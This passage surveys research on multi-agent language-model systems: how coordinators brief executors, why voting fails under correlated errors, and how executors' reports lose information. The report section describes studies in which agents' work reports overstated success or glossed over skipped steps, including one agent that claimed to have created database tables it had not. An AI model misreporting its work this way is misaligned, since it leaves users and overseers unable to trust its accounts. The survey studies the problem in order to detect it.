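Coordinators differ a lot in how well they delegate. Ruan and colleagues replaced AOrchestra's usual coordinator, Gemini 3 Flash, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B and kept the same executor model. Accuracy on GAIA fell from 80% to 57%. After training on 2,000 recorded examples of good coordination, the small model reached 68%. It also made 56% more attempts and cost nearly twice as much per task, so better briefs may explain only part of the gain.

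Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, fix the boundary in advance and train a model to work within it. One model plays both roles. As the planner, it sees the user's question Q and the earlier tasks with their results:

C = {Q, (task₁, result₁), …, (taskₜ₋₁, resultₜ₋₁)}.

The executor starts with only the current task. It searches, condenses what it finds and returns a short result. The planner never receives the documents themselves, which keeps its context short and avoids exposing it directly to untrusted text.

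The planner therefore has to write tasks that make sense on their own. Suppose the user asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the first executor has found the director's name. The planner has to include that name in the next task, because a new executor asked only "Where was the director born?" wouldn't know which film is meant.

The model learns to do this from the final answers. It attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others,

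A = (R − mean of R) / σ,

where R is the attempt's reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The same score then applies to everything the planner and the executors wrote during that attempt. This is the opposite of Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding: in CoDA, an executor that perfectly answers a badly chosen task still loses credit when the final answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues report that CoDA's accuracy was up to 6% better than that of earlier methods on questions that take several searches. CoDA also stayed accurate as the retrieved documents got longer, while the other methods got much worse. Liu and colleagues argue that deleting old documents from a single agent's context wouldn't have the same effect, because a model that learned to reason with the full history would have to work from a kind it had never seen.

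*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives different jobs different amounts of background, without extra training. It keeps notes on three subjects: verified facts and finished steps, the current goal and its open gaps, and which tools and searches have worked. The planner sees all of these. An executor that only runs searches gets its task and the notes on tools, so it can avoid repeating a failed search even though it isn't told what the search is for. For subtasks such as reconciling conflicting evidence, HyMem starts a separate reasoner and gives it all the notes and the recent planning history. In the contract review, an executor that reads a bundle could manage with little background, but one that has to decide whether an order or its master agreement prevails would need more.

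HyMem also specifies what the reports contain. A search executor returns findings, evidence, sources, status and gaps. The reasoner returns a conclusion, supporting facts, sources, its confidence and its assumptions. The fields for gaps and assumptions let an executor point out what its brief left open.

With DeepSeek-V4, HyMem correctly answered 66.7% of GAIA's text-only questions, against 60.6% for the best alternative. On 150 research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, it scored 61.3%, against 56.6% for an ordinary single agent. Nearly all of that gain came from the hardest third of the questions, where the score rose from 14% to 30%. On the easiest third, it fell from 94% to 90%. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, HyMem did worse than the single agent on the research questions, scoring 25.3% against 32.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that HyMem depends on a model that can follow its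 control instructions and write reliable reports. If so, a strict boundary is a poor choice for weak models, because all useful information has to pass through a brief or a report.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coordinator that sets what each executor sees separately. The Conductor, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a small model that directs much larger ones. It writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists: the subtasks, the model assigned to each subtask, and the earlier outputs each model may read (the access list). For a programming puzzle, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm, with an empty access list, and another to write the code, with access to all earlier outputs.

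Nobody specified when an executor should see the others' work. The Conductor received a reward of 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong and 0 if the lists were unreadable. It trained for 200 rounds on 960 problems. Among other things, it learned to collect independent attempts and then have the models debate them in a final round.

With tight limits on every model's output, the Conductor's teams averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks. The best executor working alone reached 67.6% with five times the output limit. The best competing method for combining the same models reached 62.1% and used six times as many tokens as the Conductor. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the access lists, because the Conductor also chose the models and wrote their instructions. Comparing the Conductor with a smaller version comes closer to testing the briefs, because both learned to pick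 the same executors. The larger one still did better on programming problems, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to better-written subtasks.

### Cognition's objection

All of these systems rely on the coordinator, or its designer, to work out what an executor needs. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in the 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that this tends to fail. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, an executor that receives only a short message about its subtask lacks the decisions behind that subtask and misreads it. Yan proposed sharing the full record of an agent's work.

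Yan took the argument further in a session covered by jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), saying that many actions "carry these implicit decisions", which the other agents need to know about. If two executors format dates differently, their results don't fit together, even though neither has made a mistake. Executors should therefore see everything the main agent saw. Even then, executors working at the same time can't see what the others are deciding, so they may choose different styles or write the same code twice.

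The standard example splits a copy of the game Flappy Bird into separate jobs for the background, the bird and the pipes. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* points out that the pieces have to match in style and scale even if every executor has the full task. If the coordinator has already chosen a style, a better brief helps by passing that choice on. If nobody has chosen one, three forks that each have the whole conversation may still draw in three different styles. In that case, the coordinator has to settle the style before it starts them, have one executor go first, or give the whole job to one agent.

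Much of the reply to Yan is about how often such decisions come up. According to Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, a summary of an article by the software company LangChain, tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that mainly involve writing. Floyd gives the example of finding the board members of about a hundred companies, where no search depends on the results of another. Anthropic's research system does similar work. In passages that appear in Arize's *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, Anthropic says that using several agents takes about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent.

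AOrchestra's test is only weak evidence against giving executors the full history. Executors with the full history did no better than those with the instruction alone, but the executors worked one after another on questions with a single short answer, so they had few decisions to coordinate.

Yan revised his position ten months later in a post that traeai lists as *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition now says a narrower class of systems works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three such arrangements: a coding agent with a separate reviewer, a small model that consults a larger one when it needs help, and a manager that delegates to other agents.

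The reviewer starts with a clean context, contrary to the advice that executors should see everything. According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, the reviewer finds about two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe. It's hard to say how much the clean context contributes without the same figures for a reviewer that has seen the coding agent's history.

The manager seems to fit the rule less well. In Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each managed agent can run commands and test its changes in its own virtual machine, and the coordinator resolves any conflicts. Several agents can therefore write at the same time. They may still make incompatible choices, but these become visible when the coordinator combines their work.

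### Two briefs for the contract review

Executors that only read contracts make unstated decisions too. Suppose the coordinator sends this brief with each list of ten files:

> Check these ten supplier contracts for short-notice termination clauses and report back. Be thorough.

An adequate brief could read as follows:

> Objective: In the ten contracts listed below, find every term that lets the supplier end the contract with 60 days' notice or less, including no notice.
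>
> What counts: Count calendar days. List "two months", and any period in working days, as borderline. Include rights that both sides have, and rights that arise if our company changes owner. Leave out rights that arise only if we break the contract.
>
> Background: We are about to sell the company, and the buyer wants to know which supplies are at risk. Annexes can change the main text. Some contracts are orders under a master agreement in the same folder.
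>
> Tools: You may open and search the files in this folder.
>
> Limits: Don't judge whether a term would hold up in court. If a document is missing or unreadable, note it and go on. Stop once you have read all ten contracts with their annexes and master agreements.
>
> Report: Write one entry per contract, with the clause number, the exact wording, and any other term that changes it. Where you find nothing, list the documents you read. Add a line on anything else that could threaten the supply after the sale.

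The table shows how executors might deal with five invented contract terms under each brief.

| Contract term | With the thin brief | With the adequate brief |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier may leave on two months' notice | One executor lists it and another doesn't | Lists it as borderline |
| Notice is 90 days, but an annex cuts it to 30 | May stop reading at 90 | Reports both terms |
| The supplier may leave at once if the customer changes owner | May skip it, because it isn't about notice | Lists it |
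| Only the customer may leave on 30 days' notice | May list it by mistake | Leaves it out |
| An order takes its notice period from a master agreement | May report that there is no such clause | Looks it up, or notes that the document is missing |

The two months' notice is a small example of Yan's objection. Two months can be anywhere from 59 to 62 days, so both readings are defensible, but a list that mixes them is unreliable. The coordinator can't correct the list afterwards, because contracts that an executor left out don't appear in its report. Here the coordinator can prevent the conflict by choosing one reading in advance, which is much easier than settling every detail of a game's design.

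The adequate brief leaves out the other bundles, the manager's conversation and the coordinator's guess about clause 12. It does mention the sale, which the company may want to keep confidential. The coordinator could instead ask for terms about a change of owner without explaining why. The executors would then find the terms the coordinator thought of, but they would have less reason to mention a clause that lets the supplier raise its prices after a takeover.

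The adequate brief is roughly 300 tokens long, so 20 copies add only about 6,000 tokens to a job in which the executors read two million. The brief will probably still have gaps. The designer can look for them by trying the brief on the 20 contracts that someone has already read by hand and checking whether each wrong answer comes from a missing instruction or from careless reading.

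## Getting independent judgements from executors

Suppose the purchasing manager is worried about missed clauses and wants three opinions on every contract. The coordinator can give three executors the same contract and brief, hide their answers from each other, and go with the majority. The executors can't copy each other, but they still share a model, a brief and a text, and any of these can lead them to the same mistake.

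*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random errors from errors that models share on a given question, using questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. When the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors in two instances of the same model were practically uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032), as isolation should ensure. But the average errors on each question were correlated even across different models, at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Asking more instances therefore averages out the random errors but not the shared ones.

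### What a common cause costs

Suppose each of the three executors is wrong about 10% of contracts (p = 0.1). The majority is wrong if exactly two executors are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, with probability p³. If their errors are independent, the sum is

3p² − 2p³,

which comes to 2.8%.

Now suppose that in a share c of contracts a common cause, such as an ambiguous phrase, makes all three right or wrong together. In those contracts three executors are worth no more than one, and the majority is wrong with probability p. In the rest they err independently, so overall the majority is wrong with probability

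c·p + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³).

If c is one half, this gives 5% + 1.4% = 6.4%, more than twice the independent figure. Two more executors would lower the total only to 5.4%, and no number of executors could bring it below 5%. In this model, c is also the correlation between any two executors' errors.

But the correlation alone doesn't determine how much voting helps. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general formula, in which each case has its own error probability P, the same for all three voters, and the chance of a wrong majority is the average of 3P² − 2P³. Suppose the executors never misread 80% of the contracts and misread each of the other 20% with probability 0.5. Each executor is still wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation is 0.44, slightly lower than before. But the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so the extra executors don't reduce the error rate. If the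 errors are instead concentrated in 12.5% of the contracts, and each executor misreads those with probability 0.8, the majority is wrong 11.2% of the time, so voting is less accurate than using one executor.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result for questions with two answers. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. A designer therefore needs to know how many contracts the executors will probably get wrong, as well as the executors' average accuracy.

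Accounting for correlated errors also improves predictions about real votes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no screening benchmarks. They estimated the correlations from half the items and predicted the committees' losses on the other half. Their predictions reached an R² of 0.967, compared with 0.840 when they assumed independent errors.

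### MAKER and voting until one answer leads by k

Repeated votes from one model can still work extremely well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on one of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

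Each executor in MAKER makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk clockwise by one peg if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The executor returns its move and the new position, and the program puts both in the prompt for the next step.

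For each step, MAKER collects answers from separate executors until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose an executor gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it gives the odds of a right decision. The chance of one is therefore

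1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds of a correct decision are 99³ to one, or about 970,000 to one. Over 1,048,575 steps, MAKER would still make about one wrong decision on average, and the chance of making none is 34%. Requiring a lead of four multiplies the odds by another 99 and raises the chance of a run with no errors to 99%.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with k = 3. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, and MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake. The program also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. This barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

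The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the votes on a step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, it would have got about five steps wrong both times, so the result is decent evidence against a strong common cause of errors.

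One step still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the printed wrong answers the executors had read one list from the wrong end. They chose the same illegal move but wrote down different resulting positions, so MAKER counted these as two different answers, which split the wrong votes. If the wrong votes had all gone to one answer and outnumbered the right ones, a higher k would have made a right decision less likely. At p = 0.4, the chance of a right decision falls from 23% with k = 3 to 16% with k = 4.

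The method relies heavily on the puzzle's known strategy, because with it everything an executor needs fits in a short prompt, each step has exactly one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, and left finding the plan for later work. In the contract review, nobody can write such a strategy for every clause. An annex can overturn what an executor concluded from the main text, and two executors may describe the same term in different words. The voting rule would suit narrower questions, such as how many days a particular clause gives, provided most executors read the clause correctly.

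### Conformity among instances of one model

In other tasks, instances of one model make very similar choices. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group could build anything impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

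Anthropic's explanation is that only the model, the surrounding software and the context can make one agent differ from another. If all three are the same and one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too. A shared branch name isn't an error, so these examples suggest that agents may also share mistakes, but they don't measure such mistakes.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two separate wrong answers to the same problem match. The main comparison ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with and without writing out reasoning before answering, keeping each model's weights the same. On difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On open-ended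 mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Reasoning increased the overlap in all ten comparisons.

Designers still have a reason to leave reasoning on, because it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight attempts were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average. On one set of mathematics problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the available improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. But a second run is more likely to repeat a mistake when the model uses reasoning.

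An obvious remedy is to give each executor a different method. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this on competition mathematics, with instructions such as starting from small cases or working backwards, and it didn't help. The paper expresses the problem as a number of effective votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of attempts and ρ their average error correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones.

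### Briefs that suggest an answer

The brief is another common cause, and the coordinator can change it. Software engineers faced the same problem when they had separate teams write the same program and decided the output by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that later work identified ambiguities and omissions in the shared specification as an important cause. A brief that doesn't mention annexes could likewise lead all three executors to make the same mistake.

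Including the coordinator's own guess may be worse than leaving something out. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether another agent had completed a task. The models could run code, query databases and open files. The researchers then repeated each case with one added sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. They compared the majority verdict from three runs with the sentence to the majority verdict from three runs without it, so that they would not mistake random variation for an effect.

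The false sentence overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the model and the dataset. In one case, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work anyway because the expert had. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude models in the study, the model likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. More investigation didn't protect these two models, whose verdicts changed more often in the runs where they took more steps.

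A statement that a fault was present influenced verdicts much more than a request to check for it, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Even so, a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten. In the contract review, it is therefore riskier to write "the notice period is in clause 12" than "check clause 12, the annexes and any master agreement".

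A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful changes from 18% to 5% in one of the Claude models. It also reduced the share of otherwise wrong verdicts that the added sentence corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so many of the corrections lost to the warning had been luck. A coordinator with a hypothesis worth testing can collect the executors' answers first, then ask them to look at the hypothesis, and keep both sets of answers.

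The general tone of a brief matters as well. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical pieces of code and varied only the text around them. For example, asking a model to verify that code meets security standards is more reassuring than asking it to identify threats. Their measure of how far such framing moved the verdicts averaged 33.2%, compared with 23.5% for showing the models an earlier verdict. The alarming versions made the models flag more of everything, including sound code, but didn't make them better at finding flaws, and the models often couldn't point to the actual flaw. By analogy, a brief that stresses the danger of short notice might produce three executors that agree on the same false alarms.

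A suggestion's effect also depends on what other information the executor has. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a suggested number typically had no effect on a model's answers to general-knowledge questions, but for invented quantities the model returned almost exactly the suggested number. The paper notes that this may be reasonable, since the suggestion was the only information available. An executor reading a contract is between these two cases, because it knows nothing about the contract in advance but can read the text.

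### Sources that every executor sees first

Executors that search for information can also make the same error because they see the results in the same order. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), ten models searched pages of results that contained the same documents but listed either one supporting the right answer or one supporting a wrong answer first. The order had a detectable effect on nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

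Three isolated executors that type similar queries into the same search engine will probably open the same first result. The coordinator can make this less likely by supplying the documents in full or by having the executors start from different sources. Neither option helps in the contract review, where there is only one contract, so a badly scanned page affects all three executors equally.

### Using different models

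If instances of one model make the same mistakes, the coordinator could send the contract to models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this idea. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Across 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

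Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more with each other. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The data don't include the strongest models of late 2026, but this trend gives no reason to expect them to be more independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula for effective votes the panel was worth

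9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases. Changing the wording of the prompt or the temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators often disagreed. But on the items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel still amounted to only 2.7 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored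 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Mixing model families does lower the correlation. Whether it lowers the number of shared errors depends on how accurate the added model is, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show with a version of the earlier formula for two unequal error rates. The chance that both models accept a false claim is

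p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the first example of correlated errors, two executors were each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, and both were wrong in 5.5% of cases. If a model from another company that is wrong 20% of the time replaces one of them, and the correlation drops to 0.3, both are wrong in 5.6% of cases, so the replacement doesn't reduce shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A particular pair may still complement each other well, since the rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. A designer has to measure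 the overlap for each pair, because knowing which companies made the models doesn't predict it well. The same overlap is a problem when one model judges another's work.

### Searching apart and searching together

So far the executors have all answered the same question, so communication could only reduce their independence. When they search for many different things, communication may help by keeping them from wasting effort on finding the same thing twice.

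Anthropic compared isolated and communicating agents in a search for security flaws in open-source software. Each isolated agent searched its own assigned part of the code. The 45 communicating agents received the same prompt and 15 projects to search. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could choose where to look. A separate agent decided which of their findings were valid and new. Both versions used Claude Mythos Preview.

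| | Isolated agents | Communicating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Search area | Assigned parts of the core directories | Anywhere in the projects |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The difference of 266 to 21 is weak evidence of the effect of communication alone, because the communicating agents also used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories, while the isolated agents had been told to stay inside them. In the core directories alone, the communicating agents found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the isolated agents' rate.

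Only 12 flaws appear in both sets. The isolated agents therefore found nine that the others missed, even though the others had a much larger budget and access to the same code. The communicating agents built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, while the assignments made the isolated agents look in places they might not have chosen. A designer who wants good coverage could use both methods. For the manager's question about a single contract, the forum would be a mistake, because the second and third executors would read the first one's answer before giving their own. Groups of agents also often overlook a decisive fact that only one of them has, so discussion doesn't reliably pool what they know.

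### Testing independence on known cases

A designer can measure independence only on cases with known answers. The 20 contracts that someone has already read by hand are too few, because an executor that is wrong 10% of the time would make two mistakes on them, which is not enough to estimate a correlation. In Kohli's data, the number of effective votes stabilized once there were around 200 items. The company could reach that number by altering copies of the 20 contracts, for example by changing 90 days to 45 or moving the notice period to an annex. These copies would be less useful than 200 different contracts because they resemble one another, but their right answers are known and take little work to produce.

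Three isolated executors then review each test contract, using the brief the coordinator plans to use. The table compares invented results with those we would expect on average if the executors' errors were independent.

| Out of 200 test contracts | If errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One particular executor is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Two particular executors are both wrong | 2 | 11 |
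| All three are wrong | 0.2 | 10 |
| The majority is wrong | 5.6 | 13 |

Two executors are both wrong in 5.5% of cases, when independence would give 1%. The correlation is

(0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5,

and three executors are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. Eleven joint errors are clearly more than two, though the correlation itself remains a rough estimate with so few errors.

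Someone should then read the ten contracts that all three got wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a manual step like this because counting joint failures doesn't show whether they share a cause. Perhaps six of the ten errors involve the phrase "two months", which a clearer brief would fix. Three contracts might contain a legal phrase that the model misreads, so another model could help, and the last might be a bad scan. The designer can change one of these things at a time, rerun the test, and count the joint errors and wrong majorities. The correlation alone could mislead, since it can fall just because a weaker model has added errors of its own.

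The designer can use the same contracts to test how easily a brief sways the executors. The designer adds a false hint to the brief, such as a remark that an earlier reviewer found no short-notice clause, then counts how many correct answers change and compares that with the number that change in repeated runs without the hint.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for the real contracts, where nobody knows the answers. For each contract, the coordinator asks at least two separate executors whether the supplier can leave within 60 days, and at least two others whether it has to give more than 60 days' notice. Only one of these statements can be true, so if the executors accept both, those who accepted the false one share an error, and the coordinator knows this without reading the contract. The check misses every case in which they all accept the false statement and reject the true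 one, so a low count of contradictions doesn't prove that the executors are right. With the models' tendency to say yes removed, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset.

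## Gathering the reports and combining them

The coordinator now has to turn the 20 reports into one list. Unless it reopens the contracts, that list depends on what the executors wrote about their own work.

### What a report leaves out

Developers keep reports short on purpose. An example in LangChain's documentation does so because the supervisor "doesn't need to see intermediate reasoning or tool calls". *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which the coordinator received full transcripts instead. Four executors were working on a program when the coordinator suggested checking on them. The tool it used copied an executor's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the coordinator's context, and a second check did the same. The text stayed there for every later turn. Garg suspects that this was more wasteful than all the work the executors had duplicated,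 but that ranking came from the coordinator's account of its own session, not from a measurement.

Executors' reports on their own work have predictable weaknesses. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done, and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave out most actions. The more worrying finding is that when agents had departed from their plan, their reports made the work sound closer to the plan than it was, and the further they had departed, the more the reports did this. An executor that meant to read every annex and skipped four could therefore report that it had read the contracts with their annexes.

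In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by coding agents against the logs of the work and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the logs contradicted or didn't support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, and a report contains many claims, so the rate per claim is lower. In a separate collection of 339 claims, most of which agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was supposed to run, which the user discovered by restarting the server and getting the same errors. A coordinator that only reads the report would not discover such a failure.

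### Summaries, fields, quotations and saved records

A free-form summary lets the executor mention things nobody thought to ask about. But if it doesn't mention an annex, the coordinator can't tell whether there was no annex or the executor never opened it. Fixed fields make some omissions visible as empty fields. In AOrchestra, by Ruan and colleagues, a model with its own prompt compares the executor's log with the original task and lists which requirements are completed and which remain. The coordinator then doesn't have to rely on the executor's own account, though that model can also misread the log.

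When an executor quotes its evidence, the coordinator can judge a claim from the wording. Accurate quotations can still mislead if the executor leaves out relevant text, as happened with Ought's judges. When an executor reports that something is absent, such as a short-notice clause in a contract, it has nothing to quote, so the coordinator needs to know how it searched.

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a system that saves this information. Its executors investigate security alerts and must cite the tool calls that support each finding. A reviewing agent receives a summary of the findings and can open any cited call to see the search and its result. In one investigation, an executor missed the relevant events and reported finding nothing because it had used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path. The saved search showed these mistakes. Without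 it, the report might have been taken as evidence that the events had not occurred.

The reviewer also scores each finding. Of 170,000 findings, 26% scored below the level Slack calls plausible, and 15% were in the lowest band, which covers findings with no evidence or misread evidence. These scores come from another model, so they are not a measured error rate. Saved records do seem to contain enough information to check a report, however. Yang and colleagues gave a model both the report and the log, along with a guide to common kinds of false claim. Its verdicts scored 93% against human labels on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally.

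| Form of report | What the coordinator can notice | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free summary | Contradictions between reports | Anything the executor left out |
| Fixed fields | Questions without an answer | A field with a false entry |
| Quoted evidence | A misreading of the quoted text | Other text that changes the meaning |
| Saved record | Skipped files and bad searches | Whatever nobody opens the record to check |

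The forms can also be combined. For example, the coordinator can receive a short report with fields and quotations, and a link to a record that it opens only when something looks wrong.

### Reports against one continuous history

*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short reports reduce accuracy. Its coordinator directs a robot arm by giving executors subgoals, such as picking up a box, and the executors choose where and how to grip. An executor's report gives the outcome and the reason for it, the choices and revisions the executor made, any unresolved issues, and a current camera image. For comparison, a single agent with the same model and tools did all the work in one continuous conversation.

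The version with reports completed 54 of 120 attempts (45.0%), and the single agent completed 49 (40.8%). If we treat the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/120 + 0.408 × 0.592/120) ≈ 6.4 percentage points,

so a gap of 4.2 points could easily be chance. The savings are much clearer. The single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost $1.22 per attempt, compared with $0.51.

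The camera image probably matters here because it lets the coordinator check whether the box has moved without relying on what the executor wrote. A contract report has no real equivalent, because a quotation shows only the passage the executor picked.

### Losses when the coordinator rewrites an answer

Information also gets lost after a good report arrives. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), a LangChain blog post, compared ways of organising agents on 100 customer service tasks, using GPT-4o. In the supervisor version, only the coordinator could reply to the customer, so it had to restate what its executor had found. In the "swarm" version, the agents handed the conversation to one another and the active one replied directly. The swarm did slightly better throughout, and Fu-Hinthorn attributed the difference to the supervisor's "translation" of the answers.

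Giving the supervisor a tool that forwards an executor's answer unchanged reduced these errors. The tool and other changes, such as removing the supervisor's routing messages from the executors' contexts, together raised the supervisor's score by nearly 50%. The tool's share of that gain is unknown. The model is now old, and newer ones may paraphrase more accurately.

Each of these tasks also needed only one executor. A coordinator with 20 reports has to combine them instead of forwarding one, but it can still copy the parts where the wording matters. "Thirty days from receipt of notice" should reach the manager in those words, not as "about a month".

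### The coordinator as a filter

Suppose a job has ten parts and each executor gets its part wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are right in 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of runs, so 40% of runs contain at least one error. If the coordinator catches and corrects 80% of errors, a part stays wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the share of runs with an error falls to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

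In Kim and colleagues' logs, this kind of filtering gave systems with a coordinator less error amplification than independent agents. But the benefit depends heavily on the 80% catch rate. If the reports contain so little evidence that the coordinator catches only 30% of errors, 30% of runs still go wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the coordinator never introduces an error into a correct part. If it makes 1% of correct parts wrong, for instance by paraphrasing them, each part ends up wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195, and the share of runs with an error rises from 9.6% to 18%.

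False alarms are another drawback. On average, a run has 0.5 wrong parts and 9.5 correct ones. A coordinator that questions 80% of the wrong parts and 10% of the correct ones will raise 0.4 justified objections and 0.95 unjustified ones per run. About 70% of its objections are therefore mistaken, and each mistaken one means rechecking correct work.

The weakest assumption is that the executors' errors are independent. Suppose an ambiguous phrase in the brief makes all ten executors wrong together in 5% of runs, and they make no other errors. Only 5% of runs then contain an error, compared with 40% when errors are independent, but every part is wrong in those runs, so the average number of wrong parts is the same. The coordinator is also unlikely to catch the error, because it wrote the phrase and may well be an instance of the same model, and because the ten reports agree with one another.

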